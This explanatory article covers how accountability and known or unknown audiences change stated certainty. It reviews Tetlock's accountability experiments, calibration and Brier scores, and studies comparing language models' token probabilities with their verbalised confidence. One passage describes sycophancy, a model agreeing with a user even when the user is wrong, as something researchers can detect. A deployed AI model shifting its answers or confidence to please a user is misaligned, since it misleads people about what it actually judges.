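# How Accountability and Expected Audiences Change Stated Certainty in People and Language Models

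## Accountability, audiences and stated confidence: the terms and measures

A doctor believes that a patient has about a 60% chance of recovering fully after an operation. She writes "60%" in her private notes. She tells a colleague who questions the decision to operate that recovery is more likely than not, though the patient's age counts against it and the last scan was hard to read. She tells the patient, who is clearly hoping for good news, that there is every reason to be optimistic. Nobody can tell from her words alone whether all of these statements rest on the same belief, or whether the colleague's doubts sent her back to the scan and her estimate dropped to 50%.

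Psychologists call the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs or actions to others accountability. The doctor has little of it when writing the notes and a good deal when talking with the colleague. Only the expectation matters, whether or not anyone later asks for a justification, so *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, an experiment with professional regulators, uses the term "felt accountability". In the usual experiment, a researcher tells some participants that they will have to explain their answers to somebody afterwards, promises the others anonymity, and compares the groups. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a systematic review, covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* reports that about 83% of this literature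 comes from the laboratory and 73% from student samples, so the typical participant had much less at stake than the doctor does.

The answers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, also vary in certainty from one conversation to the next, and users often reveal their own opinions in how they phrase their questions.

### Who answers to whom, for what and when

Much of the theory comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In a 1985 essay, summarised in Psych Safety's *Accountability*, he criticised research on judgment for treating people as isolated information processors. He proposed thinking of them as politicians too, who want the approval of those they answer to and, other things being equal, want to get it with the least mental effort. What they do to get it depends on how accountability is arranged, so Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*,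 define accountability by who must answer to whom for what, under what ground rules, and with what consequences for passing or failing.

An audience is known if the speaker knows its views on the question, as the doctor does with the hopeful patient. A visiting specialist whose opinion of the operation the doctor has never heard is an unknown audience. The easy response to a known audience is a strategic attitude shift, which means moving one's stated position toward the audience's. A speaker who doesn't know the audience's views can't do this, and may instead turn to preemptive self-criticism, looking for objections to her own view before the audience can raise them.

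The effect of accountability also depends on when a person learns of it. Under predecisional accountability, she learns that she may have to justify herself before she sees the evidence or forms a judgment. Under post-hoc accountability, she learns this only afterwards. A doctor who knows in advance that a review board will question her can still read the scan with more care. If she hears about the board after urging the patient to have the operation, she is likely to respond with defensive bolstering, which means thinking up reasons for a position to which one is already committed. In an interview with Beck in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Tetlock described this as nearly the opposite of preemptive self-criticism and said that it makes people more extreme and more rigid. He credits better thinking to a narrow form of accountability, which is predecisional and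 to an unknown audience that the person respects. He thinks most other forms do not improve judgment at all.

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) distinguishes process accountability, being answerable for how one reached a judgment, from outcome accountability, being answerable for whether the judgment turned out right. A hospital could check whether a doctor consulted the guidelines and read every scan, or count how many of her patients recovered. Most real systems mix the two.

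Either kind of accountability can directly affect stated confidence. Tetlock and Mellers reproduce a 2007 list of standards for American intelligence analysts, mostly about process, which includes properly expressing uncertainty or confidence in a judgment. They also describe a defence that forecasters use when someone checks their results, the claim to have "made the right mistake". If underestimating an enemy does far more harm than overestimating one, a forecaster can excuse having put the probability of an attack too high. A probability chosen that way combines a belief about the attack with a view about which error is worse.

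Small differences in wording may matter too. Patil and colleagues contrast a request, "We ask that you explain" how you reached your conclusions, with a demand, "you will be required to explain". The audience may also be friendly or hostile, of higher or lower status, and curious about the participant or only grading. Two experiments labelled "accountability" can therefore put people in quite different situations, which is one reason to be careful about averaging their results.

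### How people think, or only what they say

Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock organised their 1999 review of the experiments, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, around four questions. How do different ground rules of accountability affect thoughts, feelings and actions? When does accountability weaken a bias, make no difference to it, or make it worse? Does accountability change how people think, or only what they say they think? What goals do accountable people pursue?

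What a listener can learn from a change in stated confidence depends on whether the speaker's thinking has changed. The colleague learns something about the patient's chances if the doctor lowered her figure after a second look at the scan, but only something about the doctor if she lowered it to protect herself.

One way to test whether accountability changes people's thinking or only what they report is to remove the audience and see whether their views shift back. Tetlock told Beck about "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards the audience's view and snap back once the audience has gone. Such a shift changes only what people report. Another way is to measure things that are hard to fake, such as memory. In *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, regulators who expected to explain themselves took longer over a case, recalled its facts more accurately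 and did not give undue weight to whatever they had read last. The improved recall is decent evidence that accountability changed some of their thinking, but it does not show that the certainty they then expressed accurately reflected that thinking.

The distinction between judgment and report is also less sharp than the question implies. Tetlock said in the same interview that people sometimes shift toward the audience's view without noticing. Someone who has done this would give the new answer in private too, at least for a while.

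### Numbers, hedges, predictions and complexity

Stated confidence is the certainty that a person or a model expresses, as a number or in words. Numbers are the easiest to score, but they are less precise than they look. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a survey of how people and language models express doubt, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) point out that speakers treat multiples of five as round numbers. "65%" usually means "roughly 65%", while "52%" would suggest a precision that few people have.

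Words express confidence much less precisely than numbers. A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "perhaps" or "I think", that weakens a speaker's commitment to a claim. In the research that Ulmer and colleagues survey, people use and understand "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also hedge more when they address someone of higher status or when the consequences are serious, and they strengthen a claim when they want to persuade. If the doctor's sceptical colleague runs the department, the doctor could be saying "more likely than not" out of doubt or politeness.

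In some experiments, researchers infer confidence from how extreme a participant's prediction is instead of asking about it directly. Suppose the average grade at a college is 3.0 and a participant reads a short description of one student. A participant who guesses 3.8 is treating the description as very informative, while one who guesses 3.1 is treating it as nearly worthless. This method is useful because participants don't have to think about confidence at all. However, a cautious guess may come from real doubt about the evidence or from a wish not to look foolish, and researchers can't tell which from the guess alone.

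Tetlock's own work most often uses integrative complexity, a 1-to-7 score of how many sides of an issue a writer recognises and how far the writer connects them. *The conceptual/integrative complexity scoring manual*, published in 1992, describes the steps. A text that follows a single evaluative rule scores 1, as in "The operation will work, because the surgeon is excellent." A text scores 3 if it includes at least two separate considerations without connecting them, as in "The surgeon is excellent, but the patient is old." A 5 requires some connection, such as a trade-off or an interaction. For example, a doctor might write that age matters mainly because it slows healing, so a longer hospital stay would make up for part of the risk. A 7 requires a general principle that explains how the connections work and where they stop holding. Even numbers mark transitional cases.

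Human coders score the texts, ideally without knowing which condition each text came from. Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert (1992), in *Conceptual/integrative complexity*, report that coders qualify after up to two weeks of training, once they reach 85% agreement or a correlation of .85 with an expert. Scores rise when people have more time to prepare and fall under time pressure. Longer texts also score somewhat higher, though length explains only a small part of the variation, so an audience could raise scores slightly just by making people write more.

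Integrative complexity scores measure the structure of thought and not its content, so a high score is not necessarily a sign of doubt. A doctor who sets out the case against an operation and explains how each risk offsets another can score high and still be 95% confident in the conclusion. Someone who says "no idea, fifty-fifty" can score 1. Published examples also show this difference, perhaps unintentionally. *Integrative and syntactic complexity's role in decision-making under uncertainty* illustrates a score of 1 with a participant who chose the blue ball because it "seems like the safest choice", which contains a hedge and only one reason. *Finding uncommon ground*, a study of extremist forums, illustrates a 3 with "The car is black, but it has a white stripe", which expresses no doubt. The same article counts words of certainty as a mark of low complexity, so complexity and confidence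 measures do overlap in practice, but an experiment that finds more complex writing does not by itself show lower confidence.

*Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems* gives a better account of how the two are related. It discusses actively open-minded thinking, a standard of fairness toward evidence on both sides. Integrative complexity comes close to measuring this kind of thinking, which aims at appropriate confidence. Weighing the other side should move confidence closer to the appropriate level, which means raising it in people who started out underconfident.

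Measuring complexity also does not settle whether an audience changes what people think or what they say. Suedfeld and colleagues list accountability and the nature of the audience among the factors that shift complexity scores, and say it is controversial whether people make these shifts deliberately.

### When lower confidence is an improvement

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. When a well-calibrated person or model gives 100 answers at 45% confidence, about 45 are correct. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1. It reflects calibration along with other aspects of accuracy, and lower scores are better.

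Take someone who answers 20 questions, gives 80% confidence every time, and gets 13 right. Each right answer contributes (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and each wrong one contributes (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64. The Brier score is

(13 × 0.04 + 7 × 0.64) / 20 = 0.25.

Now suppose that the prospect of an audience makes the same person more cautious, with the same 20 answers. If she lowers every figure to 65%, which is her true rate of success, the score improves to 0.2275. If she lowers every figure to 50%, it goes back to 0.25. With a single confidence level *c* for all the answers, the score works out as

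0.2275 + (*c* − 0.65)²,

and 50% is exactly as far from 65% as 80% is. The audience has helped in one case and overshot in the other. Had she got 16 of the 20 right, 80% would have been perfect to begin with, and the same drop to 65% would have worsened her score from 0.16 to 0.1825. A report that accountable people "became less confident" is therefore not yet good news or bad news. One has to know where they started.

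None of these adjustments helps her tell her right answers from her wrong ones, an ability called discrimination. Discrimination helps her more here than moving all the figures together can. Suppose she could sort the same 20 answers into ten that she gives at 90%, nine of them right, and ten that she gives at 40%, four of them right. Her average confidence is still 65% and she still has 13 right, but her Brier score falls to 0.165. A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 when she gives every answer the same confidence, and about 0.77 after the sorting.

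Tetlock and Mellers make a similar point with three analysts who must say which countries are secretly building nuclear weapons. The analysts read the signs equally well but differ in how much evidence they want before raising the alarm. In the middle range, where innocent and guilty countries look alike, they will make errors however much pressure they are under. Pressure can move the threshold, so that an analyst who dreads missing a weapons programme accuses more innocent countries. Reading the evidence more carefully could improve discrimination, the ability to tell guilty countries from innocent ones, if there are signs the analysts have missed. An experiment has to measure that improvement separately from average confidence.

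### What a language model's confidence could mean

A researcher with access to a language model can also measure its confidence without asking it how sure it is. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. On a multiple-choice question, the researcher rescales the probabilities of the letters A to D to add up to 1. If the original probabilities are 0.48, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.08, the model's confidence in A is 0.48 / 0.80, or 60%.

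Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared token probability with three other signals of confidence in 23 open models. They asked each question ten times and counted how often the most common answer came back. They also asked the models to give their confidence as a percentage and to answer in hedged wording, which they converted into probabilities using native speakers' ratings of how sure various phrases sounded. On multiple-choice questions, token probability was the best calibrated, followed by agreement across repeated answers and then by hedged wording. The percentages were the worst calibrated, and the models favoured multiples of five.

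A model's token probability is something like the doctor's private notes, and the percentage or wording it gives is something like what she tells the patient. If a user's evident opinion changes the model's wording but not its token probability, that looks like a change in the report. If both change, it looks more like a change in the judgment. This comparison is relevant to sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Researchers can also put the same question to the same model with and without an audience, with no memory of one run affecting the other, which psychologists cannot do with people.

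A model computes its token probabilities from everything in the conversation so far, including the user's opinion, so token probabilities measured in front of an audience are not a private measure of the model's confidence. Even asking for a certain style of answer can change them. Terranova and colleagues measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which would be 0.15 for a person who says 80% and is right 65% of the time. For token probability, the gap was 0.11 when the models only chose a letter and 0.28 when, after seeing a few examples, they also had to phrase the answer with a hedge.

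Token probability also means something different outside multiple choice. A model can phrase one fact in many ways, and the probability spreads over all of them, so a low figure may reflect unusual wording of a fact on which the model is quite reliable. Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options in a check on a few mid-sized models and found a gap of 0.537 for token probability, slightly worse than the 0.490 for hedged wording, though both are very poor. They describe token probability in this setting as a signal of fluency.

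Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, generally made token probability worse calibrated in these models and stated confidence better calibrated. So token probability, the supposedly private signal, is also shaped by training for an audience. People and models may also hedge for different reasons. Ulmer and colleagues connect human hedging with status, politeness and the consequences of being wrong, and a model's hedging with its training data, the conversation so far and its training to be helpful. A model that hedges more to a professor than to a student might be reproducing a pattern in human writing rather than protecting a reputation.

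The largest model in the comparison had 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Companies that sell access to the most capable models often do not release token probabilities, so outside researchers must rely on the models' answers alone.

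## Justifying opinions to a liberal, a conservative or a stranger

By the 1980s psychologists had run many experiments on accountability, and the results seemed inconsistent. Negotiators who had to justify a deal to the people they represented took a tough line and struggled to reach any agreement. People who expected to justify their impression of somebody paid more attention to evidence against it. Decision makers with insecure jobs and a sceptical board put even more resources into a policy that was already failing. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, start from these findings and ask when to expect each reaction.

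Their answer is the social contingency model, which Tetlock proposed in his 1985 essay. In this model, people are "cognitive misers", who prefer shortcuts that let them make up their minds quickly, easily and with confidence. How they deal with an audience depends on whether they know its views and whether they have already committed to a position.

Tetlock's model predicts that people who know their audience's views and haven't yet committed to a position will strategically shift their attitudes toward those views, a shortcut he calls the acceptability heuristic. When they don't know the audience's views, it predicts preemptive self-criticism, and therefore more complex thought. Once they have committed to a position, it predicts defensive bolstering, because backing down would make them look as though they lacked the courage of their convictions. People can also mix these strategies, for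 instance by guessing at a stranger's views, moving partway toward them and preparing for objections.

Each predicted result has another possible explanation that the experiment had to rule out. People might shift towards a known audience's views because they have thought hard about how that audience sees the issue, rather than because agreeing is easy. People who face a stranger might tick the middle of the scale without thinking. Committing to a position might simplify people's thinking even without an audience, because it is uncomfortable to dwell on the case against something they have just endorsed.

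### The 1983 experiment

Tetlock had already tested the first two predictions in a 1983 experiment on accountability and complexity of thought. Kunka modelled his own experiment on it, so he describes it in detail in *Sociopolitical Orientation and Self-Presentation in the Measurement of Moral Judgement* (1985). Tetlock asked four groups of participants for their positions on three controversial social issues. One group expected no discussion. The other three expected to justify their questionnaire answers face to face to another participant. One of these groups knew nothing about the partner's politics, one expected a consistent liberal, and one a consistent conservative.

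Before filling in the questionnaire, everyone wrote down their thoughts on each issue. Tetlock told the accountable participants that their partners would see the questionnaire but not the written thoughts. He hoped this would give him a record of private thinking to compare with the public answers.

Participants who expected a liberal gave more liberal answers than the control group, and those who expected a conservative gave more conservative ones. Those who expected a stranger did not shift significantly, but their written thoughts were more complex than those of the other three groups, which did not differ from one another. Participants with a known audience also shifted considerably more in their questionnaire answers than in their written thoughts, which suggests that much of the shift was for the audience's benefit.

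Since everyone wrote their thoughts before taking a position, the 1983 experiment could not test what happens to people who have already committed themselves.

### Four audiences and two orders

Tetlock and colleagues added this test in their 1989 experiment, which randomly assigned 325 participants to eight groups of about 40. The issues were affirmative action quotas, a freeze on nuclear weapons, capital punishment, and whether the University of California should start charging tuition on top of its fees.

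The researchers promised the control group anonymity. They told them to use a five-digit code of their own choosing instead of signing their names, and said that researchers at another institution would analyse what they wrote. The accountable groups received the same promise about their written thoughts, but also learned that they would have to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped discussion. As in 1983, some knew nothing about this person. Others learned that the partner was either a liberal who supported affirmative action and the freeze and opposed capital punishment and tuition, or a conservative who held the opposite view on all four.

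Half of the participants in each audience condition listed their thoughts and feelings on the issues before rating each policy on three 7-point scales, from unfair to fair, foolish to wise and bad to good. The other half rated the policies first. Accountable participants signed their names and knew that their partner would see their ratings and that the conversation would focus on those ratings.

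All accountable participants learned about the discussion before they rated anything, so in that sense accountability was predecisional for all of them. Tetlock and colleagues varied whether people wrote down their thoughts before or after committing to a position. Some other experiments instead vary when people learn about the audience.

### Scoring the thoughts

Participants' answers on capital punishment show how the coders scored integrative complexity, although nobody in the experiment scored 7. A participant who scored 1 called the practice barbaric, said that a civilised society does not kill to avenge crimes however evil they are, and could not see why some people don't understand this. A participant who scored 3 felt torn because some crimes seemed to demand death, but courts might mistakenly execute an innocent person. A participant who scored 5 began with why people disagree, contrasting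 the victim's wish for revenge with the criminal's wish for leniency, and ended up supporting the death penalty only for especially vicious crimes in which guilt was beyond doubt.

The person who scored 5 sounds surer of the conclusion than the person who scored 3. So if an audience moves someone from 1 to 3, she will probably sound less certain, but if it moves her from 3 to 5, she may sound more certain.

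Two coders scored the texts, and their scores correlated at .87. Only one coder was unaware of the hypotheses and of which condition each text came from, so Tetlock and colleagues used that coder's score whenever the two disagreed.

They also calculated how one-sided each person's thoughts were by dividing the number of thoughts on the more common side by the total. Someone who lists three points for the death penalty and one against gets 0.75, and someone who lists only points in favour gets 1. People who wrote more complex texts generally had less one-sided thoughts, with a correlation of −.80, so the two measures overlap a great deal.

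### What happened to the complexity of thought

The averages across the four issues were as follows. Complexity runs from 1 to 7, and higher attitude scores are more liberal.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, attitudes first | Attitude, thoughts first | Attitude, attitudes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
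| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

When people wrote their thoughts first, expecting an unknown audience raised complexity from 1.56 to 2.05. The rise was significant on three of the four issues, and scores on the fourth, tuition, rose but not significantly. Participants who expected an audience they knew to be liberal or conservative scored significantly lower than those who expected a stranger, as the model predicts.

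All of these averages are near the bottom of the scale. If every text had scored either 1 or 3, the rise of 0.49, from 1.56 to 2.05, would mean that the share of texts raising a second consideration grew from 28% to just over half. This is a simplification, since some texts scored 2 or 5, but it gives a fair idea of the change. Expecting to face a stranger led more people to raise a second consideration, though their reasoning remained fairly simple. The effect was still large compared with the differences among participants, at nearly 0.9 standard deviations by a rough calculation from the reported F statistic.

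People who expected a stranger also did not reach this result by listing more points. The averages for liberal and conservative thoughts add up to 2.53 per issue in both that group and the control group, leaving out neutral thoughts. Those expecting a stranger listed slightly more conservative thoughts than the control group (0.89 per issue versus 0.78) and slightly fewer liberal ones (1.64 versus 1.75).

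That change in the mix matters because the participants leaned liberal and listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones. In such a group, a conservative thought usually appears as a reservation inside an otherwise liberal argument, and a reservation raises the complexity score. Complexity correlated at .34 with the number of conservative thoughts but at only .07 with the number of liberal ones. The pattern might well reverse in a mostly conservative group.

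The participants' political lean also complicates the finding that known audiences do not make people think harder. Among people who wrote their thoughts first, one-sidedness averaged 0.74 for those who expected a conservative and 0.75 for those who expected a stranger, compared with 0.82 for both the control group and those who expected a liberal. So these mostly liberal participants did consider the other side when they expected a conservative, even if they did not connect the two sides in ways that would have raised their complexity scores. The model's contrast between known and unknown audiences probably holds best when people already agree with the known audience.

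### What happened after people had committed themselves

When people rated the policies first, accountability lowered average complexity from 1.64 in the control group to 1.39 for an unknown audience, 1.32 for a liberal one and 1.47 for a conservative one. The result for the conservative audience is the weakest. Tetlock and colleagues report a p-value of .05 for it, but their F statistic gives that value only in a one-sided test. An ordinary two-sided test gives about .10.

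The order made no difference for people without an audience, who averaged 1.56 when they wrote first and 1.64 when they rated first. Private commitment alone didn't simplify thinking, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected it to. Only people who had taken a position and expected to defend it wrote simpler thoughts.

The stranger condition produced the most striking result. Tetlock holds that people think better when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. Participants who rated the policies first were in that position when they gave their ratings. But the thoughts they wrote afterward averaged 0.66 points less complex than those of people who had the same audience and wrote first, and were simpler even than the control group's. When Tetlock described this approach to Beck, he added that people must not feel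 pressure to justify what they have already said or done. In this experiment, rating the policies minutes earlier was enough to create that pressure. Researchers now put language models in a loosely similar position by showing them their own earlier answers.

Tetlock and colleagues describe the committed participants as thinking of as many reasons as they could for why they were right, but their counts don't quite support this. Among people who rated first, the control group listed 2.97 liberal or conservative thoughts per issue, and the accountable groups listed 2.67, 2.81 and 2.89. The accountable groups' thoughts were slightly more one-sided, though the difference was significant only for the liberal audience (0.92 against 0.86). This suggests that the accountable groups were probably leaving out objections more than they were adding arguments.

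The evidence that people added arguments concerns the effect of commitment, not accountability. People who rated their opinions before writing down their thoughts listed more liberal thoughts than people who wrote first (2.16 against 1.72 per issue), and their thoughts agreed more closely with their ratings. These results include people who had no audience.

Participants listed their thoughts after giving a rating, so the experiment could not detect any thinking they had done earlier. Someone who expected to justify her opinion to a stranger might have weighed both sides while choosing a rating, then used the writing time to rehearse her case. The low scores therefore show only that accountable people stopped writing down the other side once they had an opinion to defend, not that they formed their opinions carelessly.

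### Did the attitude shifts reflect changed minds?

When people wrote down their thoughts before giving ratings, their ratings moved towards the audience's views if they knew them, averaging 4.80 in the control group, 5.49 for a liberal audience and 4.37 for a conservative one. The averages did not differ significantly among people who gave ratings first (4.64, 4.71 and 4.67).

Only people who had spent some time writing about the issues shifted towards the partner's views, although both groups knew who the partner was and that the partner would see their ratings. This surprised Tetlock and colleagues, who had reasoned that if shifting towards an audience is an easy, almost automatic habit, people should do it whether or not they have had time to think. They concluded that participants shifted because they had made a real effort to see the issues as the partner did, and this had affected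 their own views.

To test this further, the researchers adjusted for the number of liberal and conservative thoughts each person had listed. In effect, this compares people who had written down similar thoughts but expected different audiences. The shifts became smaller but did not disappear. The part that disappeared might reflect changed thinking, where people came to see things the partner's way, and the part that remained might reflect changed reporting, where people just told the partner what he wanted to hear.

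That reading may be roughly right, but the adjustment can't establish it. A count of two or three thoughts per issue is a crude measure of what someone thinks. A person might find a conservative argument more convincing than usual without listing any more conservative arguments, and her change of mind would be counted as a change only in what she reported. The opposite mistake is also possible. Everyone knew about the audience before writing, so a person who had already decided to agree with the partner could have used the writing time to collect supporting arguments. Her listed thoughts would then match her rating, and the shift would be counted as a change in her thinking.

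The missing shift among people who rated first has the same problem. The extra minutes gave people time to understand the partner's position, but also to work out which answers would make for a pleasant conversation. Tetlock and colleagues had expected socially anxious people to shift the most, but found practically no relationship, with correlations below .10. This counts slightly against the second explanation, but with about 40 people in a group, they could easily have missed a modest relationship.

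Tetlock and colleagues did not cancel the discussion and ask again, which would have shown whether people returned to their original positions. Kunka reviews earlier experiments in which researchers did cancel an expected discussion, and people either did not shift or quickly returned to their original position. However, people in those experiments may not have written out their thoughts first.

### Agreeing with the audience or moving to the middle

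Kunda also pointed out that in the 1983 experiment, Tetlock did not know what his participants thought before they heard about the audience. The 1989 experiment has the same gap. A liberal who moves to the right before meeting a conservative may be trying to agree with him, or retreating to the middle because moderate positions are easier to defend. Testing liberals who expect to meet another liberal would help separate these explanations. They should stay put or become more liberal if they want to agree, and become less liberal if they want a position that is easy to defend.

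Kunka measured the politics of 135 students at a Jesuit university in Chicago and divided them into conservatives, moderates and liberals. He asked them to respond to moral dilemmas. Some answered without an audience, and the others expected to justify their answers to a conservative or liberal university instructor. He scored the students' positions from 0 to 28, with higher scores meaning more conservative positions.

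Both liberals and conservatives moved towards the middle whichever audience they expected. Liberals averaged 8.53 without an audience, 12.13 when they expected a conservative and 11.13 when they expected a liberal, so they gave more conservative answers to a liberal instructor than they gave in private. Conservatives averaged 18.87 without an audience, 16.07 when they expected a conservative and 12.47 when they expected a liberal.

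The evidence is weak. Each group had only 15 students, and only one of the six planned comparisons between accountable and unaccountable students was significant, the one between conservatives with no audience and conservatives expecting a liberal. Kunka's case for a general move to the middle depends on the consistency of the pattern. Some students also did not believe that the discussion would happen. Still, a move to the middle could also explain part of the 1989 results. The shift from 4.80 to 4.37 before a conservative audience was towards the conservative, but also towards 4, the midpoint of the scale. The shift to 5.49 before a liberal audience is harder to explain as moderation, since it took a mostly liberal group further from the middle.

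In the 1989 experiment, people who expected a stranger averaged 4.68 and the control group averaged 4.80, so the people expecting a stranger can't have protected themselves much by choosing the midpoint. These averages give little support to Tetlock and colleagues' description of this group's positions as balanced and middle-ground, although the reasons the group gave were balanced.

In Kunka's study, only 12 of the 90 students who expected an instructor said that their answers had shifted, and only three of those described a shift in the direction their group had actually moved. Kunka also asked all the students to place themselves on a 7-point scale from liberal to conservative, and promised that this answer would stay anonymous. Without an audience, the conservatives and liberals placed themselves 1.40 points apart. Among students who expected an instructor, the gap was 0.53 or 0.73, depending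 on the instructor's politics. If these small differences are real, expecting an audience affected even an answer that students were told would be anonymous.

This is hard to reconcile with a strict division between what people think and what they report. Kunka discusses an alternative from the psychologist Hass, who treats an attitude as a range of positions a person finds acceptable, not a single point. A person whose range runs from "the death penalty is usually wrong" to "it may be justified in rare cases" can tell a liberal the first and a conservative the second without changing her mind or lying to either. In Hass's research, people were less aware of shifts within their range than of shifts outside it, which fits what Kunka's students said.

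The same could be true of confidence. Someone who thinks a claim is 60 to 80% likely might say 60% to a sceptic and 80% to an enthusiast, and be sincere both times.

### What the experiment can say about confidence

Tetlock and colleagues did not ask anyone how sure they were, but the model suggests some predictions. Shortcuts are supposed to let people make up their minds with confidence, so those who simply agree with a known audience should feel confident, and those who imagine a stranger's objections should feel less so. People who have already taken a position and leave out objections to it should become surer of it.

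The attitude ratings can't test these predictions. A participant who rates capital punishment as very unfair may feel strongly and still have doubts. An average of 4.80 could come from lukewarm participants or from a mix of passionate liberals and conservatives. Participants who rated the policies first did not rate them again after listing their thoughts, so we can't tell whether preparing a defence made their views more extreme.

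Accountability had mixed effects on how people felt. On 7-point scales, accountable participants reported more nervousness than the control group (4.30 against 3.11) and more discomfort with the experiment (4.26 against 3.15), but they also liked the experiment more and had more fun. If they had also stated lower confidence, it would have been hard to tell how much of the drop came from the objections they had thought of and how much from nervousness.

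### Answering to two audiences at once

Suppose a participant expects to defend one answer on capital punishment to a liberal and a conservative at the same time. She knows both their views, so she doesn't have to guess their objections as she would with a stranger. But she can't shift towards one of them without moving away from the other. Under the social contingency model, she will probably have to think harder, because no position is obviously acceptable to both.

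Green, Visser and Tetlock (2000), in *Coping with accountability cross-pressures*, consider another possibility, that someone under conflicting pressures will avoid answering. People can evade the decision with little mental effort by passing it to somebody else, putting it off, or leaving the situation, or they can work hard to find a complex compromise between the two views. A cognitive miser would presumably prefer to evade wherever the rules allow it. The 1989 participants couldn't, because they had to rate all four policies, and this may have made accountable people look more thoughtful than they would be in ordinary life.

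Evasion and compromise can be hard to tell apart in a short answer. "It's a difficult question and it depends on the case" might summarize a careful position like the one that scored 5, or it might be a way to avoid giving an opinion. A researcher who counted hedges would record low confidence in either case. Asking what it depends on would help, because a person who has worked out a compromise can answer.

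Conflicting audiences are common at work. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment with managers that simulated a meeting about advertisements. The managers first gave their private judgments of 12 ads, then received research data and predicted, as a number, how much consumers would like each ad. The experiment varied how informative the research was and how accountable the managers expected to be for their predictions. Collecting private judgments first improves on the 1983 and 1989 designs because it shows how much weight each manager gave to their own opinion and to the research. *Do the Right Thing* argues that accountable people may favour information that their most important constituencies find acceptable, which can make it harder for a diverse group to agree.

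According to Psych Safety, Tetlock singled out Alexander George's proposal for "multiple advocacy" in his 1985 essay. Under this proposal, people from different parts of an organisation debate a decision while the top leadership keeps its own views to itself. This removes one source of pressure, because nobody can shift towards the boss's view. The 1989 results suggest a limit, however. Advocates arrive with a position to defend, and people in that situation wrote the simplest thoughts of all, even when they knew nothing about their audience's views. Self-criticism would more likely come from listeners who had not yet taken sides.

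In his interview with Beck, Tetlock was wary of extrapolating from the laboratory to elected politicians, who answer to several audiences nearly all the time. He said that accountability to too many audiences can lead to "analysis paralysis". Politicians also try to shape their audiences' opinions while responding to them, which the participants in these experiments had no chance to do. An experimenter can say with some precision whether a participant is conforming or bolstering, but a politician who moves towards the voters may be a coward or may be doing what a representative is supposed to do.

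## Learning of accountability before or after the evidence

The participants in the 1989 experiment had no new evidence to read, and their opinions couldn't be marked right or wrong. *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (Tetlock and Kim, 1987) reports an earlier experiment in which participants read evidence, answered questions that had right answers, and were asked directly how confident they were. The experiment also varied when participants learned that they would have to justify themselves.

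### Predicting how a stranger answered

The evidence came from Jackson's Personality Research Form, a true-or-false questionnaire about people's habits and preferences. Participants saw how real test-takers had answered 16 of its items, then predicted the same people's answers to 16 others. Participants also described their impressions of the test-takers and said how confident they were in their predictions. Tetlock and Kim had the test-takers' answers, so they could compare participants' confidence with how often their predictions were right.

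One group knew that all their responses would be anonymous. Another group learned before seeing any of the test-takers' answers that they would have to justify their responses. The remaining participants learned this only after seeing the 16 answers.

Participants who learned they would be accountable before seeing the evidence formed more integratively complex impressions, made more accurate predictions, and had more appropriate confidence than both other groups. Those who learned only after seeing the evidence showed none of these benefits.

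This result is more surprising than the simple thinking of people who had to defend a policy rating they had already given. Participants who learned late in this experiment that they would be accountable had not yet made any predictions, so they had nothing to defend and could have gone back over what they remembered with the audience in mind. Whatever kept them from benefiting had probably already happened while they were reading.

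### How a warning could change the reading

Here is an invented example of how this could work. A test-taker's first few answers show that he enjoys parties and makes friends easily, so an anonymous participant decides that he is outgoing. He later answers that he avoids speaking to groups and likes to spend weekends alone, but she treats these two answers as flukes or barely notices them. When she has to predict whether he would enjoy giving a toast at a wedding, she asks herself what an outgoing person would say. The answer seems obvious, so she confidently makes the wrong prediction.

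A participant who expects to justify her predictions reads the same answers while imagining someone asking her about them. A critic would bring up the two odd answers, so she looks for an impression that explains them, perhaps that he likes company but hates attention. With this more complex impression, she makes the right prediction about the toast. She can also see which items are hard to predict, such as whether he would enjoy a party where he knows nobody.

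A participant who learns of the discussion after reading may want to be just as careful, but she has only her impression of an outgoing man to work with. If she has forgotten the odd answers or explained them away, thinking harder about that impression won't bring them back.

Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect*, similarly argue that people who think in more complex ways are less likely to ignore inconsistencies in the responses of someone whose behaviour they have to predict. They also report that in Tetlock and Kim's data, more complex thinking statistically accounted for the link between the early warning and the improvements in both accuracy and confidence.

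This fits the proposed mechanism, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because Tetlock and Kim randomly assigned who was warned but could not randomly assign how complex people's impressions were. A participant who paid more attention would probably have written a richer description and also predicted better, even if the description had no effect on her predictions.

Joan Sieber's *Effects of Decision Importance on Ability to Generate Warranted Subjective Uncertainty* (1974) suggests that making people care more about a task doesn't improve calibration the way an audience can. Sieber gave students a test and told some of them that it was their midterm exam and others that it was practice for the midterm. The two groups got about as many answers right, but the students who thought they were taking the exam were more overconfident. Tetlock and Kim's early warning improved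 calibration, so greater attention alone may not explain its effect.

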